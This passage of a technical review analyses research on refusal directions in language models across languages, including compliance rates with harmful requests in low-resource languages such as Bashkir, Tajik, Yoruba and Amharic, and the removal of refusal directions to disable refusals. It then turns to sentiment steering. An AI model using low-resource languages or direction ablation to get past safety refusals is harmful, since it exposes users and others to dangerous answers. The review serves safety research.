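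They measured the separation with the silhouette score. For each request, let a be its average distance to the other requests in its own group, and b its average distance to the requests in the other group. The score of the request is

s = (b − a) ÷ the larger of a and b

and the score of the whole set is the average over all requests. It is close to 1 when each group is tight and far from the other, and close to 0 when the groups overlap. The scores were:

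| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| German | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Thai | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Chinese | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Korean | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Yoruba | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.23 |

English has the highest score in every model, as the explanation predicts. In Gemma-2-9B, Yoruba also fits the explanation, with the lowest score and by far the highest compliance.

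Llama-3.1-8B does not fit the explanation. Its separation score is higher for Yoruba (0.32) than for German (0.22), yet it answered 82.9% of the harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% of those in German. Across the five languages other than English, better separation generally goes with worse refusal. In order of increasing score, they are German, Chinese, Thai, Korean and Yoruba, with compliance rates of 3.5%, 11.9%, 10.0%, 29.2% and 82.9%. The comparison between German and English does not fit well either, since the score for German is less than half that for English but compliance is only 1.6 points higher.

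Wang and colleagues attribute the Yoruba score to harmful requests that form a compact cluster but are poorly separated from the harmless ones. This is possible because the silhouette score depends on the ratio between a, a request's average distance to the others in its own group, and b, its average distance to the other group. If a is small enough, the score is high even when b is small. For example, suppose each activation were a single number. In one language, the harmful requests lie at 10 and 14 and the harmless ones at 0 and 4. The request at 10 has a = 4 and b = 8, so its score is 0.5, and the average over all four requests is 0.58. In a second language, the harmful requests lie at 4 and 5 and the harmless ones at 0 and 1. The average score rises to 0.75, although the distance between the group averages falls from 10 to 4. If the model refuses any request above 8, it refuses both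 harmful requests in the first language and neither in the second.

So a model can refuse poorly even when the silhouette score is high, but the example also shows that the score is a poor measure for this purpose. Refusal depends on how far a request lies along one direction, while the silhouette score uses distances in the whole activation space and so reflects any difference between the two groups. The harmful and harmless requests come from different collections, so they may also differ in length, topic or phrasing, and machine translation into Yoruba may add other differences. The average gap between the two groups along the refusal direction would be a better test.

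### A shared direction that the request fails to activate

The same direction can therefore control refusal in two languages even if the model refuses well in only one of them. Adding the vector directly shifts the model's activations towards refusal. Without the vector, the request itself has to shift them, and a request in Yoruba may not shift them far enough.

A further experiment supports this reading for the safety-aligned languages. Wang and colleagues took the harmful requests that a model had answered and pushed their activations towards the average of those it had refused. Compliance on these requests, which was 100% by definition, fell to between 0% and 25% depending on the model and language. For Korean in Llama-3.1-8B, it fell to 21.3%. This push was evidently enough to make the models refuse most of the requests they had answered. Some of the rates must be based on few requests,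 though, since Gemma-2-9B answered only 1.4% of the 572 test requests in German, or about eight.

A harmful request may produce too little refusal because the model doesn't recognise the harm, or because it recognises the harm but fails to act on it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, showed that recognition and refusal can each occur without the other. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last of the formatting tokens that follow it, just before the reply begins. Requests grouped mainly by whether they were harmful at the first position, and by whether the model would refuse them at the second. Harmful requests that the model answered therefore tended to lie among the harmful requests at the first position and among the accepted ones at the second.

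They also used steering to separate harmfulness from refusal. They took harmless instructions and appended a question about whether the prompt could cause harm. Models steered along the harmfulness direction tended to reply that it could, while models steered along the refusal direction still tended to answer "No". Adding a refusal vector can therefore make a model refuse without changing its assessment of whether the request is harmful.

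This weakens the explanation from poor separation. Wang and colleagues extracted their refusal directions from the formatting tokens after the instruction, where activations largely reflect whether the model is about to refuse. If a model is about to answer a harmful request, for whatever reason, its activation at those tokens should lie closer to the activations for harmless requests. Poor separation there may therefore be a sign of the failure to refuse rather than its cause. They acknowledge that their analysis examines a stage after the model recognises harm.

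Sarvam-30B does seem to recognise harmful requests in Indian languages, even when it answers them. Kompella and Mahajan took harmful requests in these languages that the model had previously answered, and added the harmfulness direction at layer 10 for every new token. The model then refused 65% of them, along with 4% of harmless requests. A random direction of the same length produced refusals in only about 13% of cases. They locate the failure later in the network. Of the ten experts most closely associated with harmful requests, English shares five to seven with each Indian language at layer 11, but at most two at layer 18, the last layer. All six languages may therefore share the signal for harm but not the mechanism that turns it into a refusal. Such a model might refuse unreliably in Hindi even if the request activated the shared direction as strongly as in English. So far this evidence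 comes from one model, and the overlap between experts is a correlation.

Aziz and colleagues tested the two explanations on three models that Wang and colleagues had also used, and call poor separation of harmful and harmless requests an incomplete explanation. They measured how often a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a harmless one along the direction extracted from high-resource languages. In most languages this happened more than 85% of the time, including some where the model rarely refused. But in low-resource languages the harmful requests scored lower on average, and refusal peaked at a higher steering strength.

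In the one-number example, the two languages share one direction, but no single value of α works for both. The harmful requests in the second language lie at 4 and 5, so a push of more than 4 is needed to lift both above the threshold of 8. In the first language, the model already refuses both harmful requests, and the same push would also lift the harmless request at 4 above the threshold.

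## Refusal in low-resource languages

Yoruba is the only clearly low-resource language in the original PolyRefuse. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik to the dataset to test whether other low-resource languages behave the same way. Belarusian is closely related to Russian. Bashkir is a Turkic language with many Russian loanwords, and Tajik is so close to Persian that speakers of the two largely understand each other.

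Ivanova machine-translated the requests and repeated Wang and colleagues' experiments on one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Without steering, the model answered 4.9% of the harmful requests in English and 61.5% in Yoruba. The table shows the rates for the new languages, their class in Joshi and colleagues' ranking, and the effect of adding the English refusal vector. The last column is the fall in compliance divided by the starting rate. For Bashkir, this is (87.9 − 41) ÷ 87.9, or 53%.

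| Language | Resource class | Compliance without vector | With English vector | Share of compliance removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 3 | 24.7% | 1% | 96% |
| Bashkir | 1 | 87.9% | 41% | 53% |
| Tajik | 1 | 92.0% | 43% | 53% |

In Belarusian, the English vector worked about as well as in the safety-aligned languages, even though the model had answered a quarter of the harmful requests without it. In Bashkir and Tajik, the model still answered more than 40% of them with the vector. The result was similar for Yoruba in Gemma-2-9B, where the vector removed 52% of the compliance.

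The vector reduced compliance by 47 percentage points in Bashkir and 49 in Tajik, about twice the fall in Belarusian, because compliance was far higher to begin with. Ivanova did not test a Bashkir or Tajik vector for comparison, so the transfer ratio is unknown. The rates again cover only harmful requests.

### Measuring an effect near the ceiling

Ivanova compared vectors from different source languages by removing them and measuring how much compliance rose. In English, compliance can rise by 95 points from its starting level of 4.9%. In Tajik it starts at 92.0%, so even a perfect refusal direction could raise it by only 8 points. This is a ceiling effect, and Ivanova corrects for it by dividing the change by the room that was left:

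Δ = (after − before) ÷ (1 − before)

Here the compliance rates are fractions between 0 and 1. Δ is the share of the original refusals that disappear, so it is 1 if they all do, 0 if nothing changes, and negative if the model refuses more than before. For example, removing the English direction raises compliance in Tajik from 0.920 to 0.991. That increase is small, but it eliminates about nine in ten of the original refusals (Δ = 0.071 ÷ 0.080 = 0.89).

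| Direction taken from | Effect in English | In Belarusian | In Bashkir | In Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Belarusian | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Bashkir | 0.01 | 0.25 | −1.30 | −0.91 |
| Tajik | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The English direction has a large effect in every language, and the Belarusian direction has one in every language except Bashkir. The Bashkir and Tajik directions do not reduce refusal even in their own languages. The model answers 92% of the Tajik requests both before and after the Tajik direction is removed, so without the correction, the 92% after removal could be mistaken for a strong effect.

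Removing the Tajik direction raised compliance from 25% to 72% in Belarusian and from 5% to 33% in English, so the Tajik vector must contain some of the direction that controls refusal in those languages. Ivanova overlooks this sizeable effect in concluding that neither the Tajik nor the Bashkir direction reliably changes refusal in any language.

The correction also magnifies noise when compliance is already high before the direction is removed. The confidence interval for compliance after removing the Tajik direction in Tajik is narrow, from 89.9% to 94.1%, but it corresponds to values of Δ from −0.26 to 0.26, so a modest effect could go unnoticed. The −1.30 for Bashkir looks large for the same reason. Compliance fell by 15.7 points, from 87.9% to 72.2%, and the formula divides this by the 12.1 points between the starting rate and 100%. The fall is too large to be sampling noise, but its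 cause is unclear. Removing the direction may have disrupted the model's handling of Bashkir in a way that the classifier mislabeled as refusal.

Adding the vectors would be a better test in these two languages, because compliance could fall by about 90 points. If the Bashkir vector represents refusal at all, adding it while the model processes Bashkir requests should lower compliance.

### A missing mechanism, a noisy vector or the wrong layer

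The Bashkir and Tajik vectors could fail for at least three reasons:

- The model may lack a mechanism for refusing in these languages.
- It may have one, but difference in means may estimate its direction badly.
- The direction may be recoverable, but at a different layer.

The direction that controls refusal in English also has considerable influence on refusal in Bashkir. Removing it eliminated about four fifths of the refusals that the model still gave in Bashkir, and adding it stopped about half of the harmful answers. These results are evidence that the refusal mechanism is at least partly present in Bashkir.

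Yet at layer 30, from which Ivanova extracted the English vector, the cosine between the Bashkir and English directions is about −0.01. If the Bashkir vector were the direction that controls refusal in Bashkir, the English vector would be nearly perpendicular to it and should have almost no effect on refusal in Bashkir. More likely, the Bashkir vector is a bad estimate of that direction.

The model answered 88% of the harmful requests in Bashkir, so, as with Yoruba, the average drew on few refusals. At this rate, Wang and colleagues' filter would leave roughly 15 of 128 harmful examples. With so few, accidental differences in topic, length or translation can dominate the average.

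Translation errors would add to the noise. Ivanova had no native proficiency in any of the three target languages, relied on knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian to review the translations, and was least confident about Bashkir. A mistranslated request may also no longer be recognisably harmful, and the high compliance rate would then partly reflect the translation.

Aziz and colleagues tested classification rather than steering, but their results provide some evidence that a direction from high-resource languages can work better than a noisy one computed from the low-resource language. They used a few labelled examples from each low-resource language to compute a new direction and, separately, to adjust the threshold for a direction from high-resource languages. With few examples, adjusting the threshold usually classified requests more accurately. The new directions improved as the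 number of examples grew, as one would expect if noise was the problem.

The choice of layer may matter too. When Ivanova compared directions across all layers, the Bashkir and English directions aligned best around layers 35 to 40, well after layer 30. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) found that in Llama, the features most associated with harm peaked in the middle layers for English but in late layers for the seven other languages it examined. In Qwen and Gemma, they peaked late in all eight languages. *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered* (2026) also distinguishes layers that matter for safety in several languages from layers that matter in only one.

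But the Tajik direction aligned best with the English one at around layers 20 to 25, earlier than layer 30. The explanation therefore cannot simply be that models take longer to process low-resource languages, and no single adjustment to the layer would suit both Bashkir and Tajik. The peaks may also not matter for behaviour, since a search over dozens of layers and several token positions will always find a highest value. Ivanova did not report steering with vectors from the layers where the alignment peaked.

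A few further experiments in Bashkir could separate the three explanations:

| Experiment | If the mechanism is missing | If the vector is noisy | If the layer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract the Bashkir vector from many more refused requests | Still fails | Improves | Still fails at layer 30 |
| Extract and add the Bashkir vector at layers 35–40 | Still fails | Little change | Improves |
| Add the English vector more strongly at layer 30 | Many harmful requests still get answers | Refusals keep rising | Refusals rise more when the vector is added at a later layer |

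Each experiment would need harmless requests as well, to rule out indiscriminate refusal.

More than one explanation may be true. A noisy Bashkir vector wouldn't explain why compliance was still 41% with the English vector, but a weak mechanism might. Aziz and colleagues used a classifier to detect harmful requests in six low-resource languages, and added a direction from high-resource languages whenever it flagged one. Qwen2.5-7B still failed to refuse 25.3% of all harmful requests and 52.1% of those in Amharic. Llama-3.1-8B failed to refuse 26.2% overall, and Gemma-2-9B only 0.6%. The researchers set the steering strength using high-resource data, so stronger steering might have helped. Even so, something after the point of steering seems to work less well in Qwen and Llama than in Gemma, and Ivanova tested only a Qwen model.

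### Four African languages

Oppong and colleagues asked how much of the English refusal signal appears when a harmful request is in Twi, Hausa, Amharic or Swahili. They started from Do-Not-Answer, an English collection of questions that a model should decline. Native speakers corrected a Google Translate version in each language, then wrote a second version that expressed the same harmful intent in locally natural terms. The native speakers' review makes the data more trustworthy than unchecked requests.

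For each language they extracted a vector by difference in means, then measured how much of the English vector it contains:

retained component = (r_English · r_target) ÷ (r_English · r_English) × 100%

The retained component is the cosine between the two vectors multiplied by the ratio of the target vector's length to the English vector's length, so it falls if the target vector points in a different direction or is shorter. For example, an English vector of (3, 4) and a target vector of (1.5, 2) have a cosine of 1, but the retained component is 50% because the target vector is half as long.

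At layer 16, the retained component for the corrected translations was below 10% in eleven of the twelve combinations of language and model. The highest of these was 8.6%, for Twi in Qwen2.5. Hausa retained 1.0% in Qwen2.5 and had slightly negative values in Mistral and Llama. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27.3%, although Swahili had −7.4% in Mistral. Since the cosine for Swahili in Llama was 0.46, its vector must have been about 59% as long as the English one, so both direction and length contributed to the loss.

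Local phrasing made little difference. The vectors for the translated and localised requests had cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.996, and Swahili in Llama retained 27.7% with the localised requests. Oppong and colleagues infer that the models encode the meaning of the requests but do not route it to their safety mechanisms. The similarity is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because both vectors subtract the same average of harmless requests. Anything peculiar to those requests, even if unrelated to harm, makes the two vectors more alike.

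Oppong and colleagues checked the models' behaviour by computing the probability that a reply would begin with a standard refusal phrase in English or the target language. This probability averaged 1.05% for the translated requests and 1.15% for the localised ones. These figures almost certainly understate refusal, because they exclude refusals that are worded differently or written in an unexpected language. The Swahili average was about 0.2%, while Aziz and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B refused 22.9% of harmful Swahili requests and Llama-3.1-8B refused 38.6%. The two studies used different requests, but that is unlikely to explain a hundredfold gap.

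Native speakers also read the replies and found different problems in each language. Mistral answered one harmful Swahili request in coherent, grammatical Swahili, so it evidently could interpret the request but did not refuse it. In Amharic, the models often repeated the prompt or produced corrupted script. A model that can barely write a language may have no usable refusal direction for that language. Oppong and colleagues also warn that splitting Amharic words into many tokens may distort the activations before any safety mechanism acts on them.

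### Harmless requests that look harmful

Aziz and colleagues found that a direction extracted from high-resource languages separates harmful from harmless requests even in languages where models rarely refuse. Balani and Panda (2026) argue in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* that this test was too easy. The harmless requests were ordinary instructions that differed from the harmful ones in style and vocabulary, so a classifier could tell them apart without detecting harm.

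Balani and Panda trained classifiers on English activations from Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B and applied them to nine other languages. The easy condition used the same kinds of requests as the earlier work, and the hard condition used XSTest, which matches harmful requests with similar but harmless ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. The scores below are for Qwen and use the same measure as Aziz and colleagues, the share of random pairs in which the harmful request scores higher, so 0.5 is chance.

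| Language | Easy comparison | Hard comparison |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

Aya showed much the same pattern. In Amharic, the classifier separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in the easy comparison, but it was almost useless when the harmless requests looked harmful. If the representation of harm is this weak, stronger steering will produce more refusals in Amharic without making the model better at refusing the right requests.

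Poor translation does not fully account for the drop. The researchers translated the requests back into English, and the Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese versions matched the originals about equally well. But the score fell by 0.208 in Telugu, compared with 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. Back-translation can hide errors, though. If a program translates "kill a process" too literally into Telugu, translating it back may restore the original wording, even though a Telugu reader would see a request about killing.

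The classifiers also use activations from the last token before the reply, which Zhao and colleagues found mainly represent refusal rather than harmfulness. The low scores in Amharic could therefore partly reflect the model's failure to refuse. Repeating the comparison at the last token of the request would help settle this.

In Qwen, the hard comparison worked best in English at layer 23, and the easy one at layer 13. A layer chosen with easy examples may therefore capture superficial cues better than harm itself, which makes it harder to choose the right layer for a new language.

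### Resource level, script and safety training

In Ivanova's results, compliance rises steadily as the resource class falls, from 4.9% in English (class 5) through Belarusian (3) and Yoruba (2) to about 90% in Bashkir and Tajik (1). The amount of training text may not be the only cause of this trend, because languages with little text also tend to use less common scripts, and developers are unlikely to have done much safety training in them. Belarusian may also benefit from its similarity to Russian.

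Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik all use Cyrillic, so script cannot explain why the model answered 25% of harmful requests in one of them and about 90% in the other two. A familiar alphabet doesn't guarantee refusal either. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) tested twelve European languages that all use the Latin alphabet. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 0.6% of the harmful requests in English, 2.3% in Polish, 15.4% in Lithuanian and 34.6% in Latvian.

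Serbian allows an even cleaner test, because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic and can convert one into the other exactly. In *One Language, Two Scripts*, Karne (2026) compared which internal features were active in Gemma models for 30 sentences in each script. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap was 0.58 for the same sentence in the two scripts, about 0.54 for a sentence and its paraphrase in one script, and 0.28 for unrelated sentences in different scripts. Changing the script therefore altered the representation slightly less than rewording the sentence, although the Latin and Cyrillic versions had no tokens in common. Karne did not study refusal or steer the models, and Serbian is a favourable case because both scripts are in everyday use.

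A language's script may still affect the results through the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Qwen's tokenizer produces about 8.2 tokens in Telugu and 5.2 in Amharic for each word of the English original. Balani and Panda found that languages with higher counts tended to lose more on the hard comparison. Hindi is an exception, with 5.3 tokens per English word but a small loss. With only nine languages, they could not separate the effects of token count and resource level.

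The Tajik and Persian results show how hard it is to separate these factors. Aziz and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B refused 67.0% of harmful requests in Persian, while the larger Qwen model that Ivanova tested refused 8% in Tajik. The languages are very similar, but Persian uses the Arabic script and has much more text online. Converting the Tajik requests into Persian script, without changing the words, would show how much of the gap comes from the script and the training text written in it.

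Resource level alone does not determine refusal. In Aziz and colleagues' tests, Gemma-2-9B refused 86.2% of the harmful requests in Swahili, nearly four times as many as Qwen2.5-7B, although both developers had the same amount of Swahili available on the web. The models may have been trained on different amounts of Swahili, or Gemma's safety training may have generalised better.

Faruna (2026), in *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, reports an apparently stronger counterexample. Adding an English refusal vector to Qwen2.5-7B raised refusals of harmful requests from 2% to 51% in Igala, a Nigerian language with about two million speakers, but lowered them from 11% to 1% in Arabic, which has far more text. The Arabic result is doubtful because Aziz and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B refused 82.5% of harmful Arabic requests without steering, so Faruna's method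 may have missed most Arabic refusals. The Igala gain is also uncertain because, when Faruna checked a sample of outputs by hand, most of the supposed refusals from the smaller models were expressions of uncertainty about the language.

Safety training is the hardest factor to isolate, because developers seldom publish how much of it they did in each language. Ivanova classifies languages as safety-aligned, partially aligned or strongly misaligned by how often the model refuses in them. Attributing the failure of vectors from misaligned languages to misalignment is therefore nearly circular, since it means little more than that refusal can't be extracted from languages in which the model rarely refuses.

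Krasnodębska and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of safety training, because they changed it while keeping the original training text the same. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model whose refusals had been disabled. It gave harmful answers to 54% of requests in Latvian and 58% in Slovenian. Training on refusals in all twelve languages lowered these rates to 8.9% and 1.8%. Training on English refusals alone worked about as well, lowering them to 6.2% and 2.1%. After English-only training, however, a 70-billion-parameter model still gave harmful answers to 19.8% of requests in Slovenian, compared with 1.5% after training in all twelve languages.

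They also trained the smaller model on one language at a time. Latvian and Lithuanian gave the least protection in other languages, much as Bashkir and Tajik gave the least effective vectors. But every language in this experiment had the same number of example refusals, so a shortage of them cannot explain the weaker protection. A model's lower proficiency in the source language may itself limit how well refusal carries over.

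## Sentiment, and vectors too large for the target language

A refusal vector can succeed even if the model answers a harmful Hausa request in English, but a vector meant to make the model write cheerfully in Hausa has to change the content of the text while the model keeps writing in Hausa. Laurent and colleagues tested sentiment steering in eleven languages, using vectors made from lists of positive and negative words. Such lists are easier to obtain for a language like Javanese than the labelled sentences that sentiment vectors usually require. Laurent and colleagues attribute some of the failures in low-resource languages to the vector's length rather than its direction, since a length that suits English may be far too large for Javanese.

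### From word lists to steered text

The three models, Gemma-3-4B, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, are base models, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. The words come from NRC-VAD, a lexicon of English words that people rated from 0 (unpleasant) to 1 (pleasant). Laurent and colleagues kept words above 0.8 as positive and words below 0.2 as negative. The lists in the other ten languages are machine translations that keep the English ratings, so a positive English word still counts as positive in Javanese even if its translation is less pleasant.

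They built and applied a vector in five steps:

1. Run each word through the model on its own and average the activations of its tokens at every layer. In Qwen3-4B, for example, *abhorrence* consists of three tokens.
2. At each layer, take the difference in means between positive and negative words.
3. Rank the layers by how well a simple classifier separates positive from negative words there. Try steering at all layers, the best half and the best five, and keep whichever works best in the target language.
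4. At each chosen layer, train a second classifier, made of decision trees, and keep only the entries of the vector that the trees use.
5. While the model writes, add α times these entries to the activation of the latest token at every chosen layer, or subtract them for negative sentiment.

The fourth step was essential because adding whole vectors in Qwen and Llama often turned the text into gibberish, in one case at an α of only 0.2. The fifth step makes the intervention stronger than α suggests, because each layer passes its output to the next and the additions accumulate. In Gemma-3-4B, steering at all 34 layers worked best for many languages.

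The test prompts were 1,000 neutral openings, such as "The building stood next to the road." Gemini, Google's language model, wrote them in English and translated them. The researchers steered the continuation of each prompt once towards positive sentiment and once towards negative, which gave 2,000 continuations per language. A continuation counted as a success only if it had the intended sentiment and was in the prompt's language.

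To set α, they tried 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0 on 50 other prompts. They chose one value per model for each vector and used it in all eleven languages. For the English vector, they chose 0.5 for every model. This was the lowest value they tried, so a smaller α might have worked better in some languages.

### Losing the sentiment and losing the language

The English vector gave these results in Gemma-3-4B. The last column is the success rate divided by the share of text in the right language.

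| Target language | Success rate | Text in the right language | Right sentiment, among text in the right language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95.0% | 99.8% | 95% |
| German | 90.7% | 98.4% | 92% |
| Basque | 54.7% | 96.0% | 57% |
| Hausa | 54.6% | 90.0% | 61% |
| Javanese | 37.8% | 66.0% | 57% |
| Sundanese | 25.6% | 50.3% | 51% |

The success rate in Sundanese is less than half the rate in Basque, mainly because half of the Sundanese continuations are in some other language. The last column shows that when the model stays in Sundanese, the vector controls sentiment almost as well as it does in Basque. The vector may be making the model switch languages, or the model may tend to switch even without steering. Laurent and colleagues report how often the model stayed in the language for steered text only, so we can't tell which from their figures.

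The other models were much harder to steer. In Qwen3-4B, the English vector succeeded 44.5% of the time in English, 10.2% in Javanese, 9.2% in Basque, 4.7% in Sundanese and 1.8% in Hausa. Llama-3.2-3B reached 66.4% in English but only 19.6% in Basque and 9.3% in Hausa, and its rates in Javanese and Sundanese were even lower.

Llama's rate is low in Javanese partly because only 29.9% of the continuations were in Javanese. Of these, about 16% had the intended sentiment, compared with about 42% of the continuations in other languages. So the vector did affect sentiment after Javanese prompts, but mostly when the model had switched to a language in which it was easier to steer. The study doesn't report which languages the model switched to, but Indonesian is a likely candidate because it is related to Javanese and has far more text.

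Laurent and colleagues suggest that Gemma-3 responds better in low-resource languages because its tokenizer splits their words into fewer pieces. The difference in token counts seems too small to explain the results. An average Javanese prompt takes 12.6 tokens in Gemma-3 and 14.4 in Llama-3.2. Icelandic prompts take 15.1 tokens in Gemma-3, the most of any language tested, yet the English vector succeeded 62.3% of the time in Icelandic.

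These success rates also do not account for how often unsteered text has the intended sentiment by chance. A smaller experiment with vectors pooled from all eleven languages gives some idea of how much the steering contributed. On 50 Hausa prompts in Gemma-3, the success rate was 56% with the selected entries and 16% with the same number of random entries at the same layers. In Qwen3-4B, the rates for Javanese were 9% and 6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

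### Pooling words from eleven languages

Laurent and colleagues made the pooled vector from the combined word lists of all eleven languages, after removing duplicates and any word that was positive in one language and negative in another. They expected averaging to reinforce the sentiment that the languages share. The table compares the success rates of the English and pooled vectors.

| Target language | Gemma-3, English vector | Gemma-3, pooled vector | Llama-3.2, English vector | Llama-3.2, pooled vector |
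|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 54.7% | 60.7% | 19.6% | 20.4% |
| Hausa | 54.6% | 58.9% | 9.3% | 9.6% |
| Javanese | 37.8% | 37.9% | 4.7% | 4.2% |
| Sundanese | 25.6% | 27.2% | 7.5% | 5.9% |

The six-point gain in Basque is the largest in any model or language. With the English vector alone, success rates in Gemma-3 differ by 69 points between English and Sundanese, so the choice of source matters much less here than the target language. Pooling also lowers success in some high-resource languages. In Qwen3-4B, success in Chinese fell from 53.4% to 48.0%, even though the pooled lists include Chinese words and the English list does not.

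The pooled vector differs from the English one in more than direction. It is shorter, and the researchers used it with a larger α and selected its layers and entries separately. They checked how much these differences mattered for Hausa in Gemma-3:

- The original English vector succeeded in 54.6% of cases.
- Rescaled to the pooled vector's length and used with its α, the English vector reached 56.1%.
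- With the pooled vector's layers and entries as well, it reached 56.5%.
- The pooled vector itself reached 58.9%.

At most 2.4 of the 4.3 points gained therefore come from the pooled vector's direction. This 2.4-point gain in success was not statistically significant, but there was a significant gain in sentiment accuracy, which is scored regardless of the text's language.

The English and pooled methods mostly selected different entries, even at the same layer. Decision trees may pick more or less arbitrarily among entries that carry the same information, so this difference may not prove, as Laurent and colleagues say it does, that the two vectors act on different pathways in the model. Switching the English vector to the pooled layers and entries changed success in Hausa by only 0.4 points, so the choice seems to matter little there.

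The transfer ratio is unknown, so these results don't show how much is lost in transfer from English. Laurent and colleagues extracted vectors from German, Chinese, Indonesian and Javanese, but only to compare their directions and lengths, and never steered with them. Pooling did not help in Javanese, which hints that the limit is the model's ability in Javanese rather than the English source, but Javanese words are only a small part of the pooled list.

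*Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* compares a target language's own vector with one pooled from other languages. It rescales the other languages' vectors to the same length and averages them. The pooled vector matched or beat the target language's own vector in 15 of 24 averages across models and languages. Removing the part shared with the other languages from the own-language vector made it steer less well. Pooling can therefore produce a useful vector without any examples from the target language, at least for figurative language.

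### How long a push is too long

When α is too large, the model produces non-words, strings of punctuation or endless repetition, which Laurent and colleagues call linguistic collapse. With the English vector at α = 1.0, Llama-3.2 continued a Javanese prompt about sending a text message by repeating "Not. I." The English vector already caused collapse at α = 0.75 in many other languages. The pooled vector was generally more stable, though Gemma-3 was prone to collapse at α = 1.0.

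*Why Steering Works* (2026) offers a general explanation for this collapse. During training, a model's later layers only receive activations from a limited region of the space. Adding a large vector can move an activation out of this region, where the later layers are less likely to turn it into sensible text. This is an assumption of the paper's model of steering, but it fits the observed collapse.

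Laurent and colleagues argue that a steering vector of a given length moves Javanese text further out of its usual region than it moves English text. In Gemma-3, the English and Chinese sentiment vectors are the longest, peaking above 10,000. The pooled vector is about 5,000 long and the Javanese vector about 2,000, so at α = 1 the pooled vector is about 2.5 times as long as the Javanese one.

The study's "native Javanese norm" of 2,000 is the length of the Javanese sentiment vector, which is the distance between the average positive and the average negative word in Javanese. It is not the length of a typical Javanese activation. A push of 5,000 is two and a half times that distance. The study doesn't report activation lengths, so we can't tell how large the push is relative to the activation it moves.

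Vectors for concepts other than sentiment can also be shorter in languages with less training text. The harmfulness vectors in Sarvam-30B were shorter in the Indian languages than in English. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) finds a similar pattern in Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, where the vector for the assistant's persona tends to be longer in higher-resource languages.

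The pooled vector is shorter than the English one, and most of the reduction must come from including languages with short vectors. For example, parallel vectors with lengths of 10,000 and 2,000 average to a length of 6,000. Laurent and colleagues suggest that the pooled vector is shorter because the languages' vectors point in somewhat different directions. But the vectors they compared in Gemma-3 are nearly parallel, and averaging two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.98 shortens the result by only about half a percent.

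The figures of 5,000 and 2,000 are the lengths of whole vectors, but the researchers added only the selected entries. In Gemma-3, the length of these entries peaks at around 500 before multiplication by α. It is unknown whether the selected part of the pooled vector is also 2.5 times as long as the corresponding part of the Javanese vector.

### What the long vectors may contain

The cosines between whole sentiment vectors are surprisingly high. Between English and Javanese, they average 0.983 over layers in Gemma-3, 0.968 in Llama-3.2 and 0.912 in Qwen3-4B. If these vectors captured the directions that control sentiment, adding the English vector would push activations almost entirely along the Javanese direction. Yet in Gemma-3 the English vector succeeds less than half as often in Javanese as in English, and in Llama-3.2 about one-fourteenth as often. Laurent and colleagues call the Llama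 result a paradox and suggest that the model's small activations make it resistant to outside changes.

Another possibility is that the high cosines have little to do with sentiment. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) studied massive activations, a few entries of the residual stream that can be more than 1,000 times as large as a typical entry. These often occur at the first token, and the team found them in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B, among other models. Replacing them with their average values barely affected how well these two models predicted text, which suggests that the activations carry little information about what the text says.

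Such values could enter a sentiment vector when each word's tokens are averaged. Suppose one entry is 1,000 at the first token of any word and 0 at later tokens. This entry then averages 1,000 for a one-token word and 500 for a two-token word. If half of the positive words have one token and all other words have two, the positive average is 750 and the negative average is 500. The "sentiment" vector then contains a difference of 250 that reflects only word length. If the same happens in two languages whose real sentiment components have a length of 25 and are perpendicular, the cosine between the whole vectors is still 0.99.

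The way the vectors' lengths change from layer to layer fits this explanation:

| Model | Length of the sentiment vectors | Massive activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Constant from layer 1 until the last layers | In the Llama-3 family, a jump in an early layer, then little change until near the end |
| Qwen3-4B | Constant from layer 6 until the last layers | A jump at layer 7, then little change through the middle layers |
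| Gemma-3-4B | Rises, peaks in layers 15–25, then falls | In the older Gemma-2 family, a rise followed by a fall |

*House of Cards* (2024) describes the patterns of massive activations in the Llama-3 and Gemma-2 families. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the pattern in Qwen3-4B and find that the first token's activation stays nearly the same whatever the input.

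Laurent and colleagues did not test this explanation. It depends partly on whether their averages included the token with the massive value, which can be a special marker at the start of the text instead of the first part of the word. The cosines are a poor guide to steering in any case, because they mainly compare entries that the researchers never added. In Gemma-3, a selected part with a length of 500 makes up only about 0.25% of the squared length of a vector with a length of 10,000.

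Massive activations could also explain why whole vectors produced gibberish even in English. The vectors would add part of an extreme value to ordinary tokens, which do not normally have one, and models can be very sensitive to these values. When Owen and colleagues set massive activations to zero in Llama-3.2-3B, the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts the next token) on Wikipedia text rose from 7 to more than 18,000.

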